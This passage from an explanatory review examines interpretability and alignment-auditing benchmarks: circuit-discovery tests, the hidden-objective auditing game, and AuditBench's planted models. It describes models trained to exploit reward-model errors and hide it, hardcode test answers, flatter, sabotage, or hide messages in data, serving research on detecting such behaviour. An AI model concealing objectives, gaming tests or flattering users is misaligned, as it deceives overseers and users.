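| SAE latents | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Gradients measure how much a small change to each part of the input would affect the decision. Relevance patching modifies this calculation. Both beat the ten examples alone in all three groups. But prefilling beat every white-box tool when the models explained themselves truthfully. Relevance patching beat the best black-box result only when the models gave no explanation (by 3.3 points) or a false one (by 3.7 points).

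Relevance patching showed its largest gain over the examples alone, 6.4 points, when explanations were truthful. This was also the only situation where asking the model worked better than relevance patching. A study that tested only truthful models and left out prefilling would have reported its largest white-box gain without comparing it to the method that worked better.

Zhong and colleagues also put a limit on how much a tool can add. Let *D* be the examples, *V* the model's explanation, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new input and *Y* the model's decision on it. If Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, then

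$$0 \le \mathrm{Acc}^*(D,V,W) - \mathrm{Acc}^*(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}$$

The term *I* measures how much the tool's output reveals about the decision beyond what the investigator already knows. If a truthful explanation has already revealed the whole rule, *I* is zero and no tool can help. The lower limit of zero applies only to an ideal predictor, which can ignore useless information. Such information can distract a real investigator, and in two of the three groups, accuracy was lower with circuit tracing than with the examples alone.

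The team also examined why some tools failed by measuring, for a sample of the car models, how much of the variation in each tool's scores depended on whether a field was part of the hidden rule. This accounted for about 56 per cent of the variation for relevance patching and 0.1 per cent for gradient-weighted SAE latents. Many of the other white-box scores mostly reflected which field the model was reading, such as "brand", regardless of whether it affected the decision.

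Another baseline reduces the apparent value of looking inside the model. A simple program searched for decision trees that fitted the ten examples and took a majority vote among them. It scored 77.1 per cent for models without explanations and 78.5 per cent for models with false explanations, where relevance patching scored almost the same. But the program was designed for hidden rules that are decision trees, and an investigator of a real model would not know the form of the rule.

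Zhong and colleagues then had an AI agent try 78 variants of the investigator over about 25 hours, using only car models without explanations. The best variant beat relevance patching by 2.0 points on the car models, 1.4 points on the other two kinds of decision and 0.8 points on models with false explanations. The shrinking lead might reflect some overfitting to the car models, but all three differences are small enough that they could be mostly due to chance.

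Pando suits gradient methods because its task is largely to find which visible fields affect a decision, and gradients measure that influence. Its SAEs came from a public collection trained on the original Gemma models, so they may have lacked latents for the rules added later. The rules were also much simpler than most behaviour that worries safety researchers. The results therefore support including prefilling among the baselines more strongly than they support a general ranking of white-box tools.

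## Circuit analysis judged on a few published circuits

Some interpretability tools try to find or explain a circuit, the part of a model that carries out a particular task. Testing such a tool requires a circuit that people already understand, but few exist, so researchers have relied on the same handful of published analyses. Some of the language models now used as investigators were trained on those analyses.

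### How GPT-2 Small picks the right name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) asked how GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Each of the model's 12 layers has 12 attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. Wang and colleagues traced the task to 26 heads. The most important ones work in three steps:

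1. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has appeared before.
2. S-inhibition heads use this signal to steer later heads away from "John" (the S stands for subject).
3. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

To test this circuit, the researchers replaced the output of each head outside it with that head's average output over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. They then measured how far the model's raw score for "Mary" exceeded its score for "John". The difference averaged 3.56 for the full model, and the circuit alone came within 0.46 of that. Researchers call this closeness faithfulness.

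Wang and colleagues' explanation had gaps. When they disabled the name mover heads, the score difference fell by only 5 per cent because backup heads took over. A simpler circuit without the backup heads came within 0.1 of the full model, so the less complete explanation was more faithful. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, and found differences as large as 3.09. They did not study what the MLPs contribute.

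### From case study to answer key

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the indirect object identification (IOI) task because the answer is a single token, the sentences follow controlled templates, and earlier findings are available for comparison. According to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), most successful mechanistic explanations concern similarly narrow tasks with fixed inputs.

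In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) treated published circuits as the correct answers when testing their algorithm, ACDC. ACDC works backwards from the model's output. It replaces the signal on one connection at a time with the signal from a different prompt, and removes the connection if the model's predictions hardly change. They then checked which of the remaining connections belonged to the published circuit.

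One test was Greater-Than, where GPT-2 Small must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had also found. But Conmy and colleagues warn that published circuits used as answer keys probably include irrelevant connections and miss important ones.

The results also depended on the settings, and the best settings differed between tasks. On two small artificial models, ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with those from other prompts, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. Scoring by the task's own measure helped on Docstring, a task about completing Python documentation, but hurt on IOI. A developer with only five tasks could easily pick settings that happen to suit those tasks.

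### Models built to contain a known circuit

*InterpBench*, by Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), avoids human answer keys by training 86 small models to contain known circuits. Most start from a short program, such as one that counts how often "x" has appeared. The researchers assign each step of the program to a part of a new model. During training, they replace a part's activations with those from another input and reward the model if its output changes as the program's would under the same swap. They also swap activations in the unassigned parts and penalise the model if its output changes.

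ACDC and subnetwork probing had performed about equally well on circuits found by hand, but ACDC was clearly better (*p* ≈ 0.0004) on 16 InterpBench models, whose circuits are known. Testing on hand-found circuits may have hidden a real difference between the tools. But Gupta and colleagues noticed that their training method produced very small gradients, which may put subnetwork probing at a disadvantage because it relies on gradients. The models are also tiny, and each performs only one task.

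### Scoring an agent against human explanations

After locating a circuit, researchers still need to explain what each component does. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent to do this and examined how to evaluate it. They used six published analyses: indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 Small and in Pythia-160M, Greater-Than, completing acronyms, recalling an object's colour, and tracking which object is in which box.

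The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, received 20 prompts and the list of components in the circuit. It could see where a head attended, translate a component's output into likely next tokens, and replace activations with those from other prompts. It made an average of 14.2 tool calls per component before settling on an explanation. Claude then grouped components with similar functions. Haklay and colleagues scored the results in three ways:

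- **Component explanations:** how often a judge, GPT-5, matched the agent's explanation of a component to the correct published description.
- **Group explanations:** how often the judge did so for the agent's explanation of a whole group.
- **Grouping:** how many components fell into the right group, under the best one-to-one match between the agent's groups and the experts'.

The agent scored fairly well but rarely matched the experts perfectly. A simpler system, which gave Claude a fixed set of experimental results and asked for an explanation in one step, did about as well.

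Some of these scores are easy to achieve without understanding the circuit. The Greater-Than answer key has only two groups, one of four MLPs and one of eight heads, so knowing each component's type is enough to place all twelve. In the box task, 40 of the 64 listed heads share one description, so a system that gave every head that description would be right for 62.5 per cent of them.

### Recalled and guessed answers

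Haklay and colleagues prompted Claude to describe the IOI circuit without tools. It listed the correct name mover, S-inhibition and induction heads by layer and number. It also listed all three duplicate token heads but wrongly included two others. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorized parts of the circuit.

This was hard to notice from the agent's work. Claude did not mention recognising the task, most of its explanations avoided the published terms, and it still made mistakes. On the box task, Claude said it did not know the published circuit, but it guessed a broadly similar sequence of steps.

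To test whether Claude relied on the experiments, Haklay and colleagues mixed the IOI results with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy barely changed at moderate noise levels but fell substantially once shuffled results made up more than 70 per cent of the mixture, so Claude was not just reciting the paper. But the test does not show how much memory helped when the results were clean, because a model might use memory to interpret clear evidence and still be misled by strong contrary evidence.

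### When the human explanation is incomplete

The answer key may be wrong in some of the places where the agent disagreed with it. The published analysis of Pythia-160M describes one head as attending to the previous token. Across 150 general texts, the head attended most to that token only 42 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence against the label, because the head might still behave as described on IOI sentences.

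The evidence from the box task is stronger because it uses the task's own prompts. In the published analysis, 40 "value fetcher" heads find the object in the requested box. But over 500 prompts, 28 of these heads attended most to the correct object less than half the time, and one did so only 2 per cent of the time. An agent that described such a head accurately could lose marks for disagreeing with the paper.

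### Exchanging components

Haklay and colleagues therefore proposed a score that needs no human explanations. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the model. They exchanged the weights that control where each head looks (KQ), then separately those that control what it copies (OV). The distance between the heads is

$$\mathrm{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}}+\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

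where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the exchange changes the model's predictions. For each head, let *a* be its average distance to the others in its group and *b* its average distance to the nearest other group. The head's score is (*b* − *a*)/max(*a*, *b*), and a grouping's score is the average over its heads. It is high when heads are easier to exchange within groups than between them.

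| Task | Random groups | Experts | Agent, average | Correlation with expert agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.51 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | 0.38 |

The last column shows the correlation between two rankings of the systems' groupings, one by the score and one by the grouping measure above. Expert groupings always scored higher than random ones, so the score measures something relevant. But the correlation was almost zero for IOI in Pythia-160M.

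The score also does not depend on the explanations, so a correct group with a nonsensical description scores just as well. It does not prevent memorisation either, because an agent that recited the published IOI groups would score 0.21. An agent with access to the weights could compute the distances and choose the highest-scoring grouping without explaining anything. Haklay and colleagues present the score only as a proof of concept.

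### Faithful circuits that match the model less well

Measuring faithfulness doesn't require a human answer key either, and the MIB suite uses it to compare circuit-finding tools. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, by Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), tests whether faithfulness favours the right circuits. They used four published circuits (IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and acronyms) and ten from InterpBench. They ran four discovery methods on each task with 30 random seeds, producing 1,680 circuits, each the same size as the known circuit for its task.

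They measured faithfulness, *F*, on 100 validation prompts by comparing the circuit's predicted probabilities with the full model's. On 100 held-out prompts they measured *Q*, usually the share of answers on which the circuit and the model agreed. For Greater-Than, *Q* was the share of correct answers. A pair of circuits counts as misranked when

$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad\text{but}\quad F(W) > F(B)$$

so that choosing the more faithful circuit, *W*, means choosing the one that does worse on new prompts. The table gives results for the four published tasks. In the first two columns of results, signals from other prompts replaced those outside the circuit. In the last, zeros did.

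| Discovery method | Misranked pairs | Average loss in *Q* when misranked | Misranked pairs with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 42.9% |

With signals from other prompts, the average loss was one or two prompts in a hundred, so some of these reversals could be due to chance. The larger failures are harder to attribute to chance. Geng and colleagues also made alternative circuits by swapping some connections in the known circuits for others. When they used zeros on Greater-Than, faithfulness misranked 53.4 per cent of the pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points.

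Geng and colleagues think the replacement signals contribute to the misrankings by changing the inputs to the components that remain in the circuit. They restored some of the original signals in 100 cases where the misranking had persisted on held-out prompts, and this corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts in 96 of them. In 60 cases, restoring about 5 per cent of the eligible groups of connections was enough. They tried up to 50 restorations per case, so it would help to know how often the same search could reverse a correct ranking.

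This result is evidence of a Goodhart effect, since a more thorough search for faithful circuits can produce a worse one. It does not directly show whether a method has recovered the mechanism, and Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can give the same answers as the model by a different route. They also measured *Q* with signals from other prompts, so *Q* may have some of the same distortion.

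The experiment also showed that one of the published circuits was a poor reference for scoring methods. The IOI circuit agreed with the model on 99 per cent of held-out answers, but the Docstring circuit agreed on only 34 per cent. Three of the four methods found circuits of the same size that did slightly better on average. A test that rewards overlap with the Docstring circuit could give these better circuits lower scores.

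### Leaked answers and tuning need different remedies

A leaked answer can inflate a score on a test's first run, but mainly for tools that use language models. Tuning can inflate any tool's score, including ACDC's.

| Remedy | Leaked answers | Tuning on a few tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the language model for the answer without tools | Can reveal recall | No effect |
| Use a circuit published after the model's training data ends | Prevents recall if the agent cannot search the web | Helps until developers tune on it |
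| Use new prompts for the same circuit | No effect | Reduces luck with particular prompts |
| Fix all settings, then test on new kinds of task | Helps only if the answers are unpublished | Directly tests whether the gains carry over |

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) built a test from 84 InterpBench circuits. They chose less familiar circuits to reduce the risk of leaked answers, and left out IOI because agents might remember it. Their agent chose the correct role from five options for as many as 79 per cent of the components, compared with 44 per cent for always choosing the most common role.

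Using less familiar circuits does not prevent guessing. Khan and colleagues also ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 31 of the tasks without their prescribed sequence of experiments. It described the overall task correctly as often as their own agent did (76.7 per cent), but in four cases it worked out the task from example inputs and outputs alone, without loading the model.

They then tested their agent on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, published after the language models' reported training cutoffs. Gemini 3.1 Pro had been the best at describing the InterpBench tasks, but it correctly explained only one of this circuit's ten components, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight. One circuit is too few to rank the two models, but the reversal is a reason to test agents on circuits from naturally trained models as well as on small artificial ones.

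## Auditing games that reuse the same planted models

A planted behaviour, like a published circuit, is a fair test only for investigators who do not already know the answer. Researchers have nonetheless reused the same planted models, because only a handful existed until 2026.

### The original game

The best-known auditing game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues. It involves reward models, which learn to predict how people would rate a language model's answers. Developers use these predictions as a training signal, so a language model can score higher by exploiting their systematic errors. If a reward model overrated recipes that contain chocolate, for example, a language model might learn to add chocolate where nobody wants it. The researchers trained a model to exploit such errors and conceal that it did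 so, then asked others to find this planted Goodhart effect.

*Open source replication of the auditing game model organism* reports that four human teams investigated the model and three found its hidden objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. This suggests that access matters, but one team's failure is weak evidence. Even if all four teams had worked under the same conditions, three successes would be compatible with a true success rate from 19 to 99 per cent.

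More games would narrow that range, but people cannot play the same game again once they have learned the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) adds that auditors vary in skill and that recruiting enough experts for reliable statistics is nearly impossible. Anthropic therefore replaced the human auditors with a language model, which can start each attempt with no memory of the last one.

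This investigator found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 per cent. They acknowledge that they used the same game to develop and test the investigator. They took steps to avoid overfitting, and pooling may well help in other games, but they measured the improvement on only one target, and repeated runs on that target can't replace tests on new ones.

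Anthropic then publicly released a replica of the game's model, based on Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B, along with its training data, as a benchmark for new auditing methods. The training data includes documents that describe 52 supposed errors of reward models.

One later project, *When are concealment features learned*, uses the replica to study SAE latents. It builds on a comparison of 3,573 pairs of concealing and confessing answers, which found 43 latents that were consistently more active during concealment. This is a reasonable way to study concealment in a known model, but the latents would be poor evidence of an SAE's value in an auditing game on the same model, because finding them required knowing which answers concealed something.

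### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

AuditBench reduces dependence on a single target. Its 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, and each has one of 14 planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues made four models for each behaviour. They planted the behaviour with either example conversations or invented documents about PRISM-4, then used one of two kinds of further training to make the model less likely to disclose it.

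The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, can always chat with the model. Sheshadri and colleagues tested chat alone and 12 additional tools. They ran 16 attempts per model in each of the 13 configurations, or 896 attempts per configuration. The investigator submits ten guesses at the end of each attempt and succeeds if a language-model judge decides that any of them matches the planted behaviour.

| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
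|---|---|
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools, without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of answering in a chat. In user sampling, it writes the user's side of the conversation. Both tools, like prefilling, helped only when a second language model wrote varied prompts for them. That model can supply up to 100 prompts at a time, so the best tools also examined far more of the target's behaviour than an investigator would normally see by chatting.

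SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. They helped most on a model that is sceptical of AI regulation, where they raised successes from 1 to 8 in 16 attempts. But activation oracles, which translate activations into sentences, reached 14 on the same model, and two of the tools with generated prompts reached 15.

The design may understate what SAEs can do. The investigator received a fixed report on the latents active during 50 general questions and could not run the SAE on its own prompts. Many planted behaviours appear only in particular situations, such as discussions of specific laws. The SAEs also came from a public collection for the original Llama model, which may have been a handicap here, as in Pando.

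In the original game, Anthropic found that interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to success. The two experiments used different models, investigators and tools, so both results can be right. But researchers who relied only on the original game would probably have expected interpretability tools to do much better on AuditBench than they did.

Sixteen attempts per model reduce the effect of luck in individual investigations, but there are still only 14 behaviours. If a tool's advantage over chat alone had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across behaviours, the average advantage over 14 independent behaviours would have a standard error of 6.7 points, however many attempts the researchers made.

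### Tuning on twelve of the test models

Repeating full investigations for every design decision was impractical, so Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models using two quick substitute scores. For the first, a language model read a tool's output and made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. For the second, a judge given the behaviour decided whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it. The researchers used the second score to choose among 11 thresholds for filtering the SAE output, 15 thresholds for another white-box tool and nine steering strengths.

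Recognising evidence for a known behaviour is much easier than working out an unknown one, so a tool can do well on the second score without helping an investigator. On a model that hardcodes the answers to programming tests, the SAE returned latents for the input and output formats of programming contests. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour. In two thirds of the attempts that offered text completion, the investigator never used it.

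The 12 development models cover six of the 14 behaviours, each planted in both ways and followed by the milder training against disclosure. The headline rates include these 12 models. For animal welfare, one of the six behaviours, the paper reports 60 successes in 64 attempts with chat alone, or 16 attempts on each of four models, two of which are in the development set. The March 2026 summary by Sheshadri and colleagues also says the results cover all 56 models.

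The figures in the paper's text limit how much this could matter. Text completion with generated prompts succeeded in 520 of its 896 attempts. It failed at least once on the development models, so at most 191 of those successes came from them and at least 329 came from the 704 attempts on the other 44 models. Chat alone succeeded 318 times, at least 29 of them on the development models, so at most 289 were on the others.

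| Models | Best tool | Chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 58.0% | 35.5% |
| The 44 outside the development set | at least 46.7% | at most 41.1% |
| Eight with behaviours absent from the development set | at least 77.3% | at most 60.2% |

The same reasoning applies to the 14 models in the last row, which combine invented documents with the milder training. The best tool succeeded in 86.6 per cent of attempts, and chat alone in 40.2 per cent. Six of the 14 models belong to the development set, and the other eight have behaviours that were not used in tuning.

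The best tool's lead therefore cannot come entirely from the development models. The lead is at least 5.7 points on the 44 other models and at least 17 points on the eight with new behaviours, and probably more in both cases. User sampling with generated prompts also helped with a behaviour outside the development set, excessive praise for researchers at Anthropic. It succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another, while chat alone rarely succeeded on either. The evidence for SAEs is weaker because their best example is a development model.

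A smaller overlap affects the test of whether models disclose their planted behaviors. Sheshadri and colleagues ran this test with prompts and answer openings that they describe as absent from training, but at least two of the openings appear word for word in the list they used to generate the training material. The reported disclosure rates may therefore be slightly too low, though this does not directly change the tools' success rates.

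### Whether the models behave as documented

An investigator can observe a planted behaviour only if the model shows it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that every AuditBench model showed its behaviour more often than the original Llama model did. This is a weak test, since even a small increase would pass.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, set a higher one before looking at the results. They screened 13 AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B, a smaller language model from Alibaba, using prompts that should trigger each behaviour. For example, a user who claims to work at Anthropic asks for feedback on a badly designed safety test. To pass, a model had to meet two criteria:

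- It showed the behaviour in more than half of its answers to these prompts.
- Its rate exceeded that of the original Qwen3-14B by more than 20 percentage points, even at the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval.

Seven of the 13 passed. The six that failed were supposed to flatter users, defer to their mistakes, promote PRISM-4, favour Russian interests, write reward functions that are easy to exploit, or hide messages about AI welfare in synthetic data.

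These are not the Llama models behind AuditBench's headline rates, and a larger model may have learned the behaviours better. A failure can also mean that the original model already behaves similarly. Many ordinary language models flatter their users, for instance, so a model with planted flattery is hard to tell apart from them.

The result still matters for how people interpret success rates. If a model rarely shows its documented behaviour, a tool that observes behaviour accurately will seem to fail. An investigator can also succeed with a guess that would fit almost any model if ordinary models show the same behaviour. For example, the AuditBench investigator reliably found flattery by chatting with the Llama models, and flattery would be a sensible guess about many language models.

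Kane and colleagues screened the models to get a clean test of their own method, which trains a small share of a model's weights on examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has a hidden tendency towards that behaviour should learn it faster than the original model. The method distinguished all seven models from Qwen3-14B. Because the researchers fixed the screening criteria in advance, they could not drop models on which the method had failed. But the result applies only to models that clearly show their behaviour, and the method needs an auditor who already suspects the right kind of behaviour. The researchers used AuditBench's published descriptions to choose examples of related behaviours.

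Planted models can also have unintended faults. In an early version of AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues found that some models invented the user's next message after finishing their own answer. This happened in 20.3 per cent of the transcripts they sampled, almost always with models given the stronger training against disclosure. On average, 11.2 per cent of the examples in that training had mistakenly taught the models to write as the user. The team corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment.

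The success rate for chat alone is about 37 per cent in the March 2026 summary and 35.5 per cent in the corrected paper. The summary also describes a somewhat different investigator, so the fault may not explain the whole change. Comparing a new tool with the published rates requires using the same versions of the models and the investigator.

### How public answers can reach the investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues published the models, their training data and descriptions of all 14 behaviours. This lets others check and extend their work, but an investigator could also use the descriptions to succeed without examining the model. Each behaviour belongs to four of the 56 models, so an investigator that always submitted the same ten behaviours from the list would be right about 40 models, if the judge accepted the published descriptions. That is 71.4 per cent, compared with 58.0 per cent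 for the best tool.

Claude Haiku 4.5 cannot have learned the list from the AuditBench paper, because the model already existed when the team ran the experiments. A newer investigator might have been trained on the paper, and the target would give it a strong hint by calling itself PRISM-4. The team also generated 40,000 training documents about PRISM-4 for each behaviour, or 560,000 in all. Copies could spread the answers further if they end up in the web text that developers use to train later models.

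The answers can affect the result even if the investigator does not know them. The best tools rely on another language model to write prompts. If that model had seen the list of behaviours, it might ask about Russian foreign policy or the dignity of old furniture more often. The tool would then seem good at finding hidden behaviours in general, although its prompts would suit only these 14. Developers can cause the same problem by reading the list and adjusting a tool until it finds more of the behaviours.

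White-box tools can also overfit by recognising traces of the models' training data instead of the behaviour itself. This might happen if a developer trained a tool on activations from the public models to name each behaviour. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, found one such trace when they rebuilt models with four of the AuditBench behaviours. After the usual training on invented documents, their Qwen3-14B models gave Harry Potter a 55 per cent chance of being real, compared with 1 per cent for the original. A tool could use this shift to detect that someone had altered the model without identifying the trained behaviour.

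Rebuilding the models would defeat a tool that had memorised particular weights, but not an investigator that knows the 14 behaviours. Guarding against such an investigator requires new behaviours, as in the blind game in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), which used three sabotaging models and two harmless ones.

These routes are plausible, but no published study appears to have measured how much they raise AuditBench scores. One simple check would be to give the investigator the original Llama model under the name PRISM-4 and count how many of the 14 behaviours appear among the investigator's ten guesses. Repeating this with an unfamiliar name would help separate recall from guesses that fit any language model. If the investigator named many more of the listed behaviours under the name PRISM-4, it would probably be recalling the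 benchmark.

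## How the planting method changes which tool succeeds

A planted model can be an unrealistic target even if its answers are secret. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by fine-tuning, or training a finished model further, on a small set of examples about one topic. This can leave traces in the model's activations that ordinary training would not, and a tool may succeed only because it finds those traces.

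### Traces of narrow training

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 planted models with the originals from which they were made. They ran both versions of each model on 10,000 texts that had nothing to do with the planted topic. For each of the first five token positions *j*, they calculated the average difference in activations at the middle layer:

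$$\bar{\delta}_j = \mathrm{mean}\left(h^{\mathrm{planted}}_j - h^{\mathrm{original}}_j\right)$$

They read this difference in two main ways. Patchscope inserts the difference into a prompt that would normally make the model repeat a word, and records which words the model predicts instead. Steering adds it to the model's activations while the model answers an ordinary request.

One of the models had learned to give risky financial advice. Patchscope returned words such as "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the researchers steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks.

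They then gave these readings to an AI investigator and graded its description of the planted training from 1 to 5. A 2 usually meant the investigator had found the broad topic, and a 4 required specific details. Each question in the table is one prompt sent to both versions of the model.

| What the investigator had | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
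| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions only | 39% | 1% |

On AuditBench, by contrast, the most successful tools relied on varied prompts, though the two experiments differed in more than the planting method.

Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict the documents better by always being prepared for cakes. To test this, they removed the planted model's shift along the direction δ̄ and left the rest of its activations unchanged:

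$$\tilde{h} = P\,h^{\mathrm{original}} + (I-P)\,h^{\mathrm{planted}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar{\delta}\,\bar{\delta}^{\top}}{\lVert\bar{\delta}\rVert^2}$$

Here *P* picks out the part of an activation that lies along δ̄, and *I* − *P* keeps the rest. All three tested models became worse at predicting their training documents. Two became better at predicting unrelated text, as the overfitting explanation implies. The third became slightly worse, but replacing other directions in that model also did some harm.

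Mixing ordinary web text into the training data weakened the traces. Adding 4,000 unrelated texts to 40,000 documents about a false fact weakened them a lot, and with 40,000 unrelated texts no investigator averaged above grade 2. In one small Llama model, however, the mixing also weakened the planted belief. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no readable trace. Minder and colleagues therefore advised researchers to mix in as much unrelated data as they can without losing the planted behaviour.

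### One behaviour planted in seven ways

A model that shows its behaviour more often is easier to investigate, whatever the training method. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools did better on some types of AuditBench model than on others, but they had not matched how often the models showed their behaviours. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, did so for three harmless behaviours:

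- **Cakes:** the model believes eight false facts about baking, such as that cakes need an oven at 450°F.
- **Italian food:** the model favours Italian dishes when it discusses food.
- **Submarines:** the model brings up submarines when it discusses military matters.

They planted each behaviour with three kinds of data: transcripts of example conversations, invented documents, and pairs of answers for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a model more likely to give the preferred answer in each pair. They used each kind with and without an equal amount of unrelated data, which gives six methods.

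The seventh method, integrated DPO, imitates how a behaviour might arise by accident. OLMo 2 1B is a small language model whose training data are public, so the researchers could repeat the DPO stage of its original training. They changed or added less than 2.5 per cent of the answer pairs to introduce the behaviour. They also made a version of every model using Google's Gemma 3 1B, and with some repeats this produced 61 models.

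The researchers adjusted the amount of training and the learning rate until models for the same behaviour showed it about equally often. For OLMo, the rates were roughly 30 per cent for cakes, 12 per cent for Italian food and 77 per cent for submarines. Nearly all the models' rates were within 6 percentage points of the integrated version's.

The main tests applied four tools to the difference between the planted model and an earlier version of it: activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. The logit lens converts activations into the words they would favour if they were the model's final output. The Jacobian lens does the same but corrects for changes that later layers normally make.

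The table shows the average probability that the logit lens gave to words related to the behaviour, using the better of OLMo's last two layers. It excludes the submarine models trained on documents because their ordinary answers already revealed too much.

| Training method | Cakes | Italian food | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 0.2% | 0.3% | 3.4% |
| DPO, mixed | 0.03% | 1.9% | 9.5% |
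| DPO, unmixed | 0.07% | 0.1% | 20.8% |
| Transcripts, mixed | 0.01% | 0.01% | 16.2% |
| Transcripts, unmixed | 0.04% | 0.02% | 68.7% |
| Documents, mixed | 2.1% | 0.01% | excluded |
| Documents, unmixed | 2.4% | 0.02% | excluded |

The smallest values may be noise, but the largest value in each column comes from a different method. The behaviour appears easiest to read when planted with documents in the cake models, mixed DPO in the Italian food models, and unmixed transcripts in the submarine models. A developer who tested only one of these groups would draw a conclusion that the other two don't support.

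Rankings also changed between OLMo and Gemma, and sometimes between tools. Most consistently, integrated DPO had one of the two lowest scores with activation oracles and steering for every behaviour. Steering worked better at the middle layer for Italian food but at later layers for submarines.

Chance variation in training does not seem to explain these differences. When Szablewski and colleagues repeated the cake training with the data in two other orders, the scores barely changed. This is weak evidence, though, because the tools scored poorly on most of the cake models, and low scores have little room to vary. The source of the data mattered more. Submarine models trained on fully synthetic examples were harder to read than those trained on rewritten examples from existing datasets, although both kinds mentioned submarines about equally often.

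Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) performed too poorly to be included in the main comparison. On prompts unrelated to the behaviour, only one of the 12 Gemma models tested produced more relevant latents than the noise threshold, and by a small margin. The test used one SAE at one layer with published descriptions, so it is weak evidence about better-chosen SAEs.

### Mixing in unrelated data

Mixing had no consistent effect in this study, contrary to what Minder and colleagues found. Across eight comparisons with activation oracles on OLMo models, mixing clearly lowered accuracy in two, clearly raised it in two and made little difference in four.

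One possible reason for the disagreement is the amount of training. Minder and colleagues used 40,000 documents in their mixing experiment and found that fewer documents left weaker traces. The cake models that Szablewski and colleagues trained on documents saw at most 1,440 examples, so there may have been much less overfitting for the unrelated data to remove. The unrelated conversations used with DPO and transcripts also contained many duplicates, which may have made them less effective. Neither explanation has been tested directly, but the disagreement shows that mixing does not guarantee a harder target.

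### Learning a behaviour from another planted model

A planting method that needs fewer resources made models much harder to interpret. Szablewski and colleagues collected a planted model's answers to prompts about its topic, then fine-tuned a clean model on those answers. OLMo models learned from Gemma models and vice versa. The researchers again adjusted the training so that each student showed the behaviour about as often as its teacher.

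With activation oracles, average accuracy was 41.1 per cent on the directly trained models and 16.3 per cent on their students. It fell for every behaviour and both base models. The teacher's own training still mattered:

| How the teacher was trained | Accuracy on its students |
|---|---|
| Transcripts | 28.9% |
| Documents | 21.7% |
| DPO | 5.6% |

Students of teachers trained by ordinary DPO were even harder to read than integrated DPO models (6.0 per cent against 10.8 per cent) and needed far less computing power. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning data often have an unnatural style, which makes the planted model easier to read. A student is trained only on its teacher's normal answers, so it may learn the behaviour without the style.

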